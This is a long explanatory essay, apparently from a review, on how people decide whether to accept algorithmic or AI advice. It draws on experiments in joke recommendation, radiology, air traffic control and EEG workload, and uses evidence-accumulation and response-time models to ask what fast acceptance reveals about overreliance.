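A laboratory experiment by Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, followed people as they learned how far to trust an algorithm. Participants saw how a simulated customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. Some had help from a superior algorithm, some had help from an inferior one, and some had none. The experiment also varied how quickly customers arrived. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants.

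Snyder and colleagues ran five rounds of five minutes each and paid participants both for good joke recommendations and for short waits. In the busiest condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. To see the algorithm's choice, participants had to click a button that also selected it. They could then submit that choice or pick another joke.

Longer deliberation delays everyone in the queue. If four customers are waiting, ten more seconds spent on the current one adds ten seconds to the wait of all five, or 50 seconds in total. The cost-benefit account predicts that people will rely on the algorithm more when the queue is long, and participants did. They also relied more on the superior algorithm than on the inferior one. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the superior one made better recommendations and those with the inferior one made slightly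 worse ones.

Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the algorithm was superior and the queue was busy. Everyone would have earned more by working faster, so the cost-benefit account doesn't fully explain why the other participants with an algorithm didn't speed up. Snyder and colleagues conclude that people make two decisions, whether to follow the advice and how quickly to do so.

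People who take longer to accept the algorithm's choice may therefore spend some of that time wondering whether to trust the algorithm at all, rather than comparing its choice with the customer's ratings.

In the busy condition with the superior algorithm, participants became especially fast in later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its choice. The researchers' 2022 working paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, suggests that reliance grew under heavy load because serving more customers gave people more experience with the algorithm and more feedback on its advice. Snyder told the University of Michigan that workers "have to trust an algorithm to take its advice quickly".

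Defenders of quick acceptance can point to this as a good example of people becoming faster because they had learned that a machine was reliable. But defaulting to the algorithm means accepting its advice with little or no checking. Participants risked little by doing so because the algorithm was good and a bad joke cost them at most a few cents.

They also had unusually good conditions for learning, since the screen showed what they had earned from the last customer. A physician may not find out for months, or ever, whether a reading was wrong. Even regular experience may not bring trust to the right level. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days. They used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. This difference was strong at first but tended to fade.

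### The rare wrong recommendation

Critics of quick acceptance may accept that trusting a good machine is reasonable on average but object that the average can obscure the cases that matter most. Suppose the clerk from the earlier example handles 10,000 invoices a year. On 9,900 ordinary invoices, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and an error costs $5. On the other 100, in foreign currencies, it is wrong 30% of the time and an error costs $100. As before, a check costs 50 cents and catches 90% of errors.

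| Policy | Cost of checking | Cost of errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $3,990 | $3,990 |
| Check everything | $5,000 | $399 | $5,399 |
| Check only foreign invoices | $50 | $1,290 | $1,340 |

Checking nothing is cheaper than checking everything, so a clerk who compared only those two policies would stop checking. The clerk would not see a problem in the AI's overall error rate of about 2.3%. But the foreign invoices account for about three-quarters of the losses, and the clerk could prevent most of those losses with 100 minutes of work a year.

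A skilled clerk would know which invoices to check, but a clerk who has merely got into the habit of clicking "accept" might not notice a foreign invoice, because accepting has been right for 99 out of 100 invoices. Participants in Snyder and colleagues' study faced less of this danger, since every customer posed the same kind of problem.

An auditor who looked at average times would have trouble telling the two clerks apart. If the skilled clerk spends 60 seconds on each foreign invoice and four seconds on each of the others, the average is about 4.6 seconds, compared with four seconds for the clerk who never slows down. The difference is obvious only when the auditor looks at the foreign invoices separately.

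## The view that time can be read only together with the choice

Average response times can't distinguish the two clerks, and people who hold the third view think no response time means much on its own. A clear case, a careless decision and a tendency to accept the advice can all lead to equally quick responses. To separate these causes, people who hold this view analyze times and choices together, using a mathematical model of how people decide.

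### Fast choices and automatic choices

The argument against interpreting decision times alone comes mainly from research on generosity and patience, where people decide without advice. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, and some had concluded that the choices people made fastest must be the automatic ones. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object that even if automatic choices are fast, a fast choice need not be automatic, because people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option.

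They imagine an experimenter who wants to know whether people automatically favor ale or bourbon. If she offers fine ales and cheap bourbons, most people will choose ale, and quickly, because the choice is easy. A second experimenter who offers cheap ales and fine bourbons will find that people choose bourbon faster, and will draw the opposite conclusion about the same population.

Krajbich and colleagues found this effect in real choices. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. Participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more often a person chose it, the faster their selfish choices were relative to their generous ones. The difference in time disappeared once the analysis allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other,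 so it does not show that selfishness is automatic.

Changing the payoffs also reversed the result. In an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, people in groups of four decided how much of their money to put into a common pot, and those who decided faster gave more. Krajbich and colleagues repeated it with 175 students at three levels of payoff. When each unit contributed paid only 0.3 units to every member, the faster half gave 14% of their money and the slower half 38%. When it paid 0.9, the faster half gave 70% and the slower half 58%. At the original level of 0.5, the faster half gave slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance.

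The same thing can happen with advice. If an AI reads 95 films out of 100 correctly, accepting its reading is usually right and often easy, while many of the readings a physician rejects will be of puzzling films. A physician who studies every film with equal care may therefore accept readings faster than they reject them. An auditor who took that gap as evidence of automatic acceptance would repeat the mistake about ale and bourbon.

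Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar conclusion in seven studies of cooperation, although Rand had co-authored the earlier experiment. Very selfish and very generous decisions were both fast, and decisions in between were slow. Evans and colleagues attribute the slow decisions to conflict between selfish and generous motives. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them cooperate more, but it didn't make them feel less conflicted or make their decisions more extreme.

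This criticism applies when people choose how long to take, not when an experiment imposes a time limit. In a later review, *Cooperation and decision time*, Evans and Rand (2018) treat chosen decision times and imposed limits as separate kinds of evidence. They conclude that time pressure makes people more cooperative, even though fast decisions are often not intuitive. The countdown in the alien-prescription experiments was an imposed limit, so the criticism does not affect that result. It does weaken the comparison between participants who happened to be fast and those who happened to be slow.

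### How evidence builds up to a decision

Evidence accumulation models represent a decision as a running total of evidence. Suppose a physician must accept or reject an AI's reading of a film. Each moment of looking adds a little evidence for or against the reading, some of it misleading because the film is grainy or a shadow resembles fluid. In the simplest diffusion model, the total starts at zero, and the physician accepts the reading when it reaches +a or rejects the reading when it reaches −a.

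The distance a is the threshold, or how much evidence the physician requires. The accumulation rate, v, is the average distance the total moves towards the correct answer each second. It is high when the evidence is clear to that physician. Random noise also pushes the total up and down. With a rate of 2 and the standard amount of noise, the total moves an average of 0.2 in the right direction in a tenth of a second, while noise typically shifts it by about 0.3 either way. The total can therefore reach the wrong threshold first, especially if the thresholds are close together.

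For this simple model, two formulas give the results:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate, while a higher accumulation rate makes them faster and more accurate, so fast decisions can be either good or bad.

For example, a physician who judges a clear film carefully, with v = 2 and a = 1, would take 0.48 seconds on average and be right 98% of the time. A physician who judges a hard film hastily, with v = 0.5 and a of about 0.71, would also take 0.48 seconds on average but be right only 67% of the time. To be 98% accurate on the hard film, the physician would need a threshold of a = 4 and an average of 7.7 seconds, 16 times as long as on the clear one.

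The times alone can't separate these two cases, but adding the accuracy can. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, proved that if a diffusion process of this kind produced the data, the choices and times together determine both the rate and the threshold. When the threshold stays constant during the decision, the calculation is short. With P for accuracy, T for mean decision time and L for ln(P / (1 − P)), it is:

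v = √((2P − 1) × L / 2T)

a = L / 2v

For the hasty physician, P is 0.67 and T is 0.48, so L is about 0.71. The formulas then give a rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.71. For the careful physician, they give a rate of about 2 and a threshold of about 1.

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments that test whether these quantities measure what their names suggest. Estimated thresholds tend to rise when experimenters ask for accuracy instead of speed, and rates tend to rise when the options are easier to tell apart. The match is imperfect because changing one feature of a task usually affects more than one part of the model.

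Even a perfect estimate of the rate would leave part of the earlier dispute unresolved. A physician's rate may be high because the film is easy to read or because the physician is an expert, and the model alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A third way to be fast

The total does not have to start at zero. A physician who expects the AI to be right may start close to the "accept" threshold, so a little favorable evidence, or a little noise, is enough to reach it. In the table below, a third physician starts at 0.42, with thresholds at +1 and −1. For these figures, wrong readings are assumed to push the total towards "reject" as strongly as right ones push it towards "accept".

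| | Rate | Threshold | Start | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Time to accept | Time to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear film, careful** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 2% | 0.48 s | 0.48 s |
| **Hard film, hasty** | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 67% | 33% | 0.48 s | 0.48 s |
| **Leaning towards accepting** | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 96% | 30% | 0.48 s | 0.96 s |

All three physicians take the same time to accept a reading. The hasty physician stands out by rejecting a third of the right readings. The leaning physician is harder to spot, because their choices on right readings are almost the same as the careful physician's. Unlike the careful physician, the leaning physician accepts 30% of the wrong readings and takes twice as long to reject a reading as to accept one.

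Slow rejections alone would not prove that a physician leans toward accepting the AI's readings, since physicians may reject readings mainly on difficult films. Their choices on wrong readings are better evidence, but a good AI makes few wrong readings. If five readings in 100 are wrong, the careful physician will accept about 0.1 of them on average and the leaning physician 1.5. An auditor would need several hundred films to tell the two apart with any confidence.

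A stronger leaning makes acceptance faster and riskier. If the third physician started at 0.8, they would accept in 0.17 seconds on average and let through 66% of the wrong readings. In this model, such a physician still looks at the film and uses what they see, but what they see is unlikely to change their answer.

In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree with Krajbich and colleagues that speed doesn't show whether a choice was intuitive. But they argue that response times are still useful when an experimenter creates a conflict and compares the same answer with and without it. In the research they cite, people read that a man was almost certainly a nurse, along with a description that made him sound like a doctor. Those who went with the description took about five seconds longer than when the two clues matched, which suggests that they had noticed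 the conflict.

A hospital could similarly compare how long physicians take to accept right and wrong readings. A physician who accepted wrong readings more slowly had probably noticed that something didn't fit. Equal times would be harder to interpret, because in the simple diffusion model all three physicians in the table accept wrong readings exactly as fast as right ones, including the careful physician who catches 98% of the errors. Real data often differ from this pattern. Fudenberg and colleagues note that correct responses tend to be faster than errors, and more elaborate models allow for this by letting the threshold change during the decision.

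### X-rays with advice from people or an AI

In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to accepting and rejecting advice. They ran two online experiments and analyzed data from 46 people in each. Participants saw X-rays of hands, arms, legs and feet, half of which showed a fracture, with a line of advice above each X-ray, such as "AI: Fractured". They pressed one key to agree and another to disagree, and if they took too long, they saw a message urging them to be quicker.

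Each participant judged the same 196 X-rays twice, once with advice labeled as coming from an AI and once from people. The label for people was "other participants" in the first experiment and "radiologists" in the second. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues expected participants to be warier of the AI, and therefore to agree with it less often and more slowly.

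Participants were slower with the AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second, but their choices hardly differed. In the first experiment, they agreed with 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice, and the label made no detectable difference. In the second, the only clear difference was for correct advice on X-rays without fractures, where they agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88%. An auditor who saw only the times might have concluded that people checked the AI's advice more thoroughly, while one who saw only the first experiment's choices might have found no effect.

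Van Maanen and colleagues used a model called the linear ballistic accumulator to explain the delay. It keeps a separate total for each answer, here "agree" and "disagree", and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. Each total starts at a random point and rises in a straight line, at a rate that varies from one trial to the next. The model represents a leaning towards agreeing as a shorter distance for the "agree" total to cover.

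The estimates suggest that participants responded more slowly because they demanded more evidence before giving either answer. The thresholds were higher for AI advice, while the accumulation rates were about the same. Participants could also have slowed down because they drew weaker evidence from the AI's advice, which would have lowered the rates, or because they leaned less towards agreeing with it.

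The evidence for higher thresholds was much stronger in the first experiment than in the second. Depending on the answer and on whether the advice was right, the estimated probability that the threshold was higher for the AI ranged from 82% to 99% in the first experiment and from 31% to 83% in the second, where 50% would mean no difference. Van Maanen and colleagues call the effect small and in need of replication. They didn't check whether participants believed the labels, although they report that most people did in similar studies.

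They found a leaning towards agreeing with advice from either source that was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. Some leaning would be sensible, because the advice was right more often than not. If the leaning is real, it matters more for overreliance than the extra caution about AI does. Participants would be leaning towards "agree" before they had examined the X-ray, and labelling the advice as AI or human would change that very little.

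However, the printed estimates don't show a consistent leaning. On wrong advice, the "agree" total had less distance to cover in both experiments. On right advice, the two distances were about equal in the first experiment, and the "disagree" distance was shorter in the second. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the "agree" distance was shorter by about 0.9 in the first experiment and by less than 0.1 in the second. The extra distance for AI advice averaged about 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

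In the best-fitting models, the distances depend on whether the advice was right. Participants could not have known that before looking at the X-ray, so the distances can't purely reflect a leaning they brought to the trial. They may reflect something else, such as a tendency for errors to be fast. In the raw choices from the first experiment, participants were correct on 82% of trials when the advice was right but only 74% when it was wrong, which suggests a leaning towards agreeing. In the second, the figures were 84% and 78% for fractured X-rays, and 88% and 90% for unfractured ones.

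### How advice changes the evidence

Advice might also change how fast evidence builds up during the decision. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) tested this in a simulation of air traffic control, reported in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Participants watched two aircraft fly towards a crossing point and had up to eight seconds to say whether they would pass too close to each other. Half the time they worked alone, and half the time a decision aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft.

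Strickland and colleagues also used the linear ballistic accumulator, with one running total of evidence for each answer. In their model, advice can speed up the total for the recommended answer (excitation) and slow down the total for the other answer (inhibition). Excitation adds to the evidence that the participant gets from the aircraft, and inhibition subtracts from it.

Suppose two aircraft are in conflict and each total has to rise by 4. Without advice, the "conflict" total rises by 2 a second and the "non-conflict" total by 1. The table shows what happens if advice changes one of these rates by 0.5.

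| Advice | Effect | "Conflict" finishes | "Non-conflict" finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | None | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| **"Conflict" (right)** | Inhibition | 2.0 s | 8.0 s |
| **"Non-conflict" (wrong)** | Inhibition | 2.7 s | 4.0 s |
| **"Conflict" (right)** | Excitation | 1.6 s | 4.0 s |
| **"Non-conflict" (wrong)** | Excitation | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |

The correct answer wins in every row, but the rates vary from trial to trial, so the wrong answer wins more often when the gap between the two is smaller. Correct advice widens the gap under both mechanisms, but it speeds up the correct answer only under excitation. Wrong advice slows the correct answer only under inhibition.

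The two mechanisms also differ when a participant ignores the aircraft, leaving the advice as the only input from the screen to either total. Strong excitation could still raise the recommended answer's total to its threshold, producing unexamined acceptance. Inhibition could not do this, because slowing one total does not raise the other.

Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions over two days. The aid was right 90% of the time, and participants working alone did about as well. When the advice was right, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, and correct answers took about as long as without advice (2.08 seconds versus 2.03). When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 89% to 73%, and correct answers took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02.

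Inhibition would produce this pattern, and when Strickland and colleagues fitted the model, they found some excitation, much more inhibition, and little change in the thresholds. They found no support for a version in which participants moved closer to the recommended answer as soon as they saw it. Van Maanen and colleagues, by contrast, report a large leaning toward the recommended answer, though participants in the two studies answered different questions for different rewards.

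By this account, participants almost always used what they saw of the aircraft before accepting the advice. They still accepted 27% of the wrong advice, compared with an error rate of 11% on similar trials without advice. Wrong advice can weaken the case for the right answer enough that people who look at the evidence still make a mistake. Participants who gained the most accuracy from right advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79).

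Participants had strong reasons not to copy the aid. Strickland and colleagues warned them that it made mistakes, and penalized accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice. People may behave differently when the aid is clearly better than they are. In a later experiment on the same kind of task (*Automated decision aids*, 2023), participants used an aid that was right 75% of the time mainly as an advisor. When the aid was right 95% of the time, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, and those who did so more tended to trust it more.

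That result suggests that a fast acceptance can mean something different when the machine is very reliable, even for the same person doing the same task. A participant with the weaker aid still needs evidence from the screen to reach an answer, but the stronger aid's advice supplies some of the evidence, so a quick acceptance may depend less on what the participant saw.

A second task may also change the process. Strickland and colleagues' 2026 guide reanalyzes an experiment in which participants also had to watch for certain aircraft call signs during some blocks of trials. Excitation from the advice was lower in those blocks, which would have given participants more time to notice a call sign before answering. But the evidence for any excitation in that experiment was weak, so we can learn less from the difference about how people come to accept advice without checking it.

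### From short trials to longer judgments

These models need many similar decisions. Strickland and colleagues collected 2,400 from each person because reliable estimates depend more on the number of trials per person than on the number of people. They acknowledge that many studies of people at work, including field studies, won't have enough observations. Van Maanen and colleagues had 392 decisions from each person, and their threshold estimates were already uncertain.

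The estimates also describe a set of decisions and can't be used to classify an individual one. Even with a fixed rate and threshold, noise makes some decisions much faster than others. An auditor might learn that a physician generally demands little evidence, but not whether the physician checked the film before accepting a particular recommendation in four seconds.

Another weakness of the calculation from accuracy and mean time is that it almost always returns an answer. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a diffusion model with a constant threshold can match any pair of averages. A better test is whether the model also predicts the full spread of times, including how many are very short or very long. A physician who accepts half of the readings without looking and studies the other half for a minute each could have the same accuracy and mean time as one who spends 30 seconds on every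 reading, and the formulas would then return the same rate and threshold for both.

Judgments that take minutes are harder to model. Participants in both sets of experiments answered within a few seconds, and the aircraft task required no visual search. A physician reading a difficult scan may search several areas, open the patient's history, compare an older film and return to the first area. Evidence would then arrive at an uneven rate, and much of the time would go to finding it. The models usually allow a fixed or slightly varying amount of time for everything except weighing the evidence. This is reasonable when everything else consists of seeing a picture and pressing a key, but less so when it includes searching for evidence.

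Researchers have begun to apply accumulation models beyond the simplest laboratory tasks. Dao, Gunawan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors*, cite work on consumer choices and on patients' preferences in health care. They also developed ways to link a model to other measurements from each decision, such as eye movements or brain activity, which could help show how people spent the time. None of this establishes that a single running total of evidence can describe a ten-minute diagnosis made with an AI's help.

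For settings with too few decisions to fit a model, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern they found with inhibition. Correct advice should improve accuracy, wrong advice should reduce it, and people should take longer when the advice is wrong. A hospital could check for this with ordinary averages if it knew which of the AI's readings were wrong and had similar films that physicians had read without the AI.

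## Do difficulty and expertise explain the link between speed and error?

Hard cases take longer to judge and lead to more mistakes, with or without advice. Fast acceptances may therefore look safe only because most of them involve easy cases. People who treat quick acceptance as a warning sign expect it to be riskier than slow acceptance when the cases are equally hard. Defenders of quick acceptance expect little difference to remain. Those who model times and choices together expect either result, depending on whether the person was fast because evidence accumulated quickly or because they needed little of it to decide.

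### How pooling misleads

Suppose a hospital reviews 950 AI readings that its physicians accepted, and counts an acceptance within ten seconds as fast.

| | Fast acceptances | Of these, wrong | Slow acceptances | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy films** | 720 | 14 (1.9%) | 70 | 1 (1.4%) |
| **Hard films** | 40 | 16 (40%) | 120 | 24 (20%) |
| **All films** | 760 | 30 (3.9%) | 190 | 25 (13.2%) |

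Fast acceptances are wrong more often than slow ones on easy films, and also on hard films. Over all films, however, slow acceptances are wrong more than three times as often as fast ones, because 95% of fast acceptances are of easy films, compared with 37% of slow ones. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. If both groups had the same mix of easy and hard films as the whole log, 8.4% of fast acceptances and 4.6% of slow ones would be wrong.

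The split by difficulty doesn't settle whether difficulty explains the link between speed and error, either. The comparison on easy films depends on a single slow error. The "hard" group may also range from mildly puzzling films to nearly unreadable ones, and physicians presumably spend longest on the hardest ones.

The table also leaves out the readings that physicians rejected. Suppose the AI was wrong on 32 of the hard films that physicians judged quickly and 48 of those they judged slowly, and physicians rejected half of the wrong readings in each group. They would have accepted 16 wrong readings quickly and 24 slowly, as in the table, even though they caught errors equally well at both speeds. To measure overreliance, the hospital has to divide the number of wrong readings that physicians accepted at each speed by the number of wrong readings they judged at that speed.

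Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave task difficulty out when they measure appropriate reliance. A published link between speed and overreliance may therefore be only the bottom row of such a table.

### Measuring how hard the case was

One remedy is to have other people judge the same cases without AI. Their error rate on a film indicates how hard it is, and their times indicate how long it takes to judge. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010), which concerns test questions, describes a simple way to use such times. It compares the logarithm of each person's time with everyone else's on the same question:

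normalized time = (log time − mean log time for the item) ÷ standard deviation of log times for the item

A score of zero is an average pace for that item, and a score of −2 is two standard deviations faster than average.

In studies of reliance on advice, the comparison times should come from people working without advice. If every physician accepts the AI's reading of a hard film in four seconds without looking at it, the average aided time will be four seconds, and nobody will seem unusually fast.

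Error rates without advice can also show whether difficult cases explain the mistakes people make with advice. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on samples that were 60% dark. Two groups with the AI misclassified 32% and 35% of those samples, while a group without it misclassified 4%. The unaided group did worst on samples that were 40% dark, misclassifying 13%, while the groups with the AI misclassified 5% and 3%. The groups with the AI therefore made most of their errors on samples that were easy without it, so difficulty can't explain those errors.

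In a two-step workflow, the time a person takes to give a first answer can indicate how difficult the case was for them. A physician who spends 90 seconds on a first answer probably found the film hard, even if colleagues found it easy. Spillner and colleagues include the first-answer time in their regression for the final time. This adjustment can mislead because the first answer may be hasty. If a physician misreads a film in five seconds and the AI makes the same mistake, the short first-answer time makes the case look easy.

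### A person's speed and an item's time demand

A more complete approach estimates the person's speed and the item's demands together. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a widely used version in 2006, according to *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018), although researchers had been fitting models to the logarithms of response times since at least 1983. In the notation of *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018), the model is:

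log Tₙᵢ = ξᵢ − τₙ + εₙᵢ, where εₙᵢ ~ N(0, 1/ωᵢ²)

Tₙᵢ is the time person n takes on item i. The item's time intensity, ξᵢ, is how much time it requires, and τₙ is the person's speed, which is zero for the average person. The last term, εₙᵢ, is the variation that time intensity and speed don't explain. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/ωᵢ, so times on an item with a high ωᵢ are predictable.

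Suppose an average physician typically needs 40 seconds for a hard film and 8 for an easy one, and ω is 2 for both films. One physician is fast (τ = 0.5) and another is slow (τ = −0.5), and both accept the reading of each film after 6 seconds.

| | Hard film | Easy film |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast physician** | Typical time 24 s; six seconds is 2.8 standard deviations fast | Typical time 4.9 s; six seconds is 0.4 standard deviations slow |
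| **Slow physician** | Typical time 66 s; six seconds is 4.8 standard deviations fast | Typical time 13 s; six seconds is 1.6 standard deviations fast |

Six seconds is a normal time for the fast physician on the easy film, but unusually fast for either physician on the hard one. An auditor could then check whether acceptances that were unusually fast for the physician and film were wrong more often.

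The model requires several people to judge each item. This is normal for a test, but in a hospital one or two radiologists may be the only people who ever read a film, so the hospital would have to estimate the film's time demand from its type or other features. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists took 34 seconds on cases where the AI had marked four or more spots and 25 seconds on cases where it had marked none. But the number of marks is a poor measure of difficulty, since looking at each mark also takes time.

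Time intensity differs from difficulty. A long form can take minutes to check without being hard, and someone can miss a subtle tumor at a glance.

The model also assumes that each person works at a steady speed. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) instead uses a model in which people can alternate between engaged and lapsed states with different response times. This would better describe a physician who usually studies the film but sometimes stops looking, because a single speed would average the two states together.

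### Differences between people and within one person

A link between speed and error can mean that fast people accept more wrong advice than slow people, or that the same person accepts more wrong advice when working faster than usual. These two comparisons can give opposite results. An expert may be faster and more accurate than a novice, while each of them makes more mistakes when hurrying.

The second comparison is the one that matters for judging a particular acceptance, and it removes lasting differences between people.

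Researchers often analyze this kind of data with mixed-effects models, which give each person and each item a separate baseline so a slow participant or a difficult image doesn't distort the average. Van Maanen and colleagues used one in their first X-ray experiment and found that participants responded 125 milliseconds faster when the advice was right.

Even with separate baselines, a model that predicts errors from a single time term can mix differences between fast and slow people with differences between one person's fast and slow responses. A safer analysis uses two terms, the person's average log time and each response's deviation from that average. Time can be split the same way for items.

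A mixed-effects analysis in *Raising the Stakes* shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone and later judged the same ones with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. The analysis covered only pictures on which the person's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and it accounted for differences between people and between pictures.

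In the group with less at stake, people whose first answer was right were more likely to resist wrong advice when they took longer to decide. Each extra standard deviation of decision time roughly tripled the odds of resisting (odds ratio 3.09), although the margin of error was very wide. This favors the view that quick acceptance is risky. However, people whose first answer was wrong were less likely to switch to correct advice when they took longer (odds ratio 0.58).

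So longer times went with keeping one's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. If people had spent the extra time on useful checking, it should have helped them recognize correct advice too. Perhaps rejecting a machine's advice takes longer than accepting it, in which case the choice would explain the time instead of the reverse.

In the higher-stakes group, longer deliberation was no longer linked to resisting wrong advice. The estimates printed in *Raising the Stakes* imply an odds ratio of about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), although the paper describes longer deliberation in this group as going with more deference to wrong advice. The model also has a single term for time, so some of these results may reflect differences between people.

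### What experience changes

A single cutoff in seconds will treat people unfairly because experts are faster. Suppose an expert typically accepts a reading in eight seconds and a novice in 20, and the logarithms of both people's times have a standard deviation of 0.5. Flagging acceptances faster than ten seconds would flag about 67% of the expert's and 8% of the novice's. Setting the cutoff at half of each person's typical time would flag 8% of both.

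In one brain-scan experiment, the slowest readers were also the ones the AI misled most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to check 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart.

With AI, the three least experienced readers took an average of 164 seconds per scan, the middle three took 126 and the most experienced three took 118. Kim and colleagues also looked at the places where the AI had raised a false alarm. The least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their ratings of those places without AI, but in only 23% with it. For the most experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. An auditor who treated fast reading as a sign of reliance on the AI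 would have picked the wrong group, though the exact figures mean little with only three readers in each group.

A larger mammography experiment found that experience protected radiologists less completely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

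| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by almost 26 percentage points when the advice was wrong, compared with less than three when it was right. Experience therefore reduced overreliance considerably, but the most experienced group still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

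The radiologists had advice on every mammogram, so they might have made some of the same errors without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats findings from simulated reading experiments as hypotheses to test further. Still, a drop of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the mammograms alone.

Dratsch and colleagues reported reading times. A graph described in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the average time per mammogram for each batch of ten and each level of experience. The times fell as the session went on. But the batch averages combine cases with right and wrong advice, so readers can't tell from these whether the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions faster than right ones.

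Experience also seems to help outside medicine. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers answered questions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. Without any AI suggestions, the two groups didn't differ significantly on the same measure, so the tutors' advantage came partly from how they handled the advice.

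### Difficulty, workload and overreliance

A task that is easy for one person may be hard for another, so in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) measured difficulty with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. As a task becomes more demanding, theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves farther back tend to weaken, so a higher ratio of theta to alpha suggests a heavier workload.

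The analysis covered 34 participants, who each identified objects in 240 blurred images. They gave a first answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. The researchers had sorted the images into easy, medium and hard using data, including accuracy, speed and confidence, from an earlier group that worked without AI. At each difficulty level, the AI was right on 64 images and wrong on 16.

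Zhang and colleagues used the EEG recorded during the first answer to sort each participant's decisions into low and high workload. These workload levels matched the original labels for 79% of the easy and hard images. The mismatches may partly be measurement error, but they also fit the idea that difficulty depends on the person.

Participants overrelied far more when their workload was high. Their odds of keeping a right answer when the AI's was wrong were about a tenth of what they were under low workload. But high workload didn't make them more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it on everything they found hard. Participants with the AI were more accurate than either alone under low workload, but less accurate than the AI alone under high workload.

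The tenfold difference is probably an overestimate because of how Zhang and colleagues counted overreliance. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI gave a different wrong answer, switching to the AI's answer counted as overreliance, but keeping the first answer didn't count at all. Such cases can only increase measured overreliance, and they are more common on hard images, where more first answers are wrong.

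For the EEG recordings, participants had a fixed six seconds for each answer, so the experiment can't show whether faster acceptances were worse. It does show that overreliance can rise with difficulty when everyone has the same time to answer. But six seconds may have been enough for an easy image and too little for a hard one, so time pressure may have contributed.

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, summarize two experiments, presumably including this one, in which people overrelied much more when decisions were difficult. They suggest that people who are very unsure of the answer have little to contribute, and so have little choice but to rely on the AI. This would make slow acceptances look risky in pooled data, because people tend to be slow on the same cases where they overrely.

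An experiment with free response times allows a more direct comparison, although the advice came from animated faces, not an AI. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor’s perceived level of trustworthiness*, Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) showed 199 people a cloud of moving dots. Participants had up to three seconds to say whether the dots were drifting left or right, and a face gave its opinion shortly after the dots appeared. The advice was always right on easy trials and right 78% of the time on hard ones.

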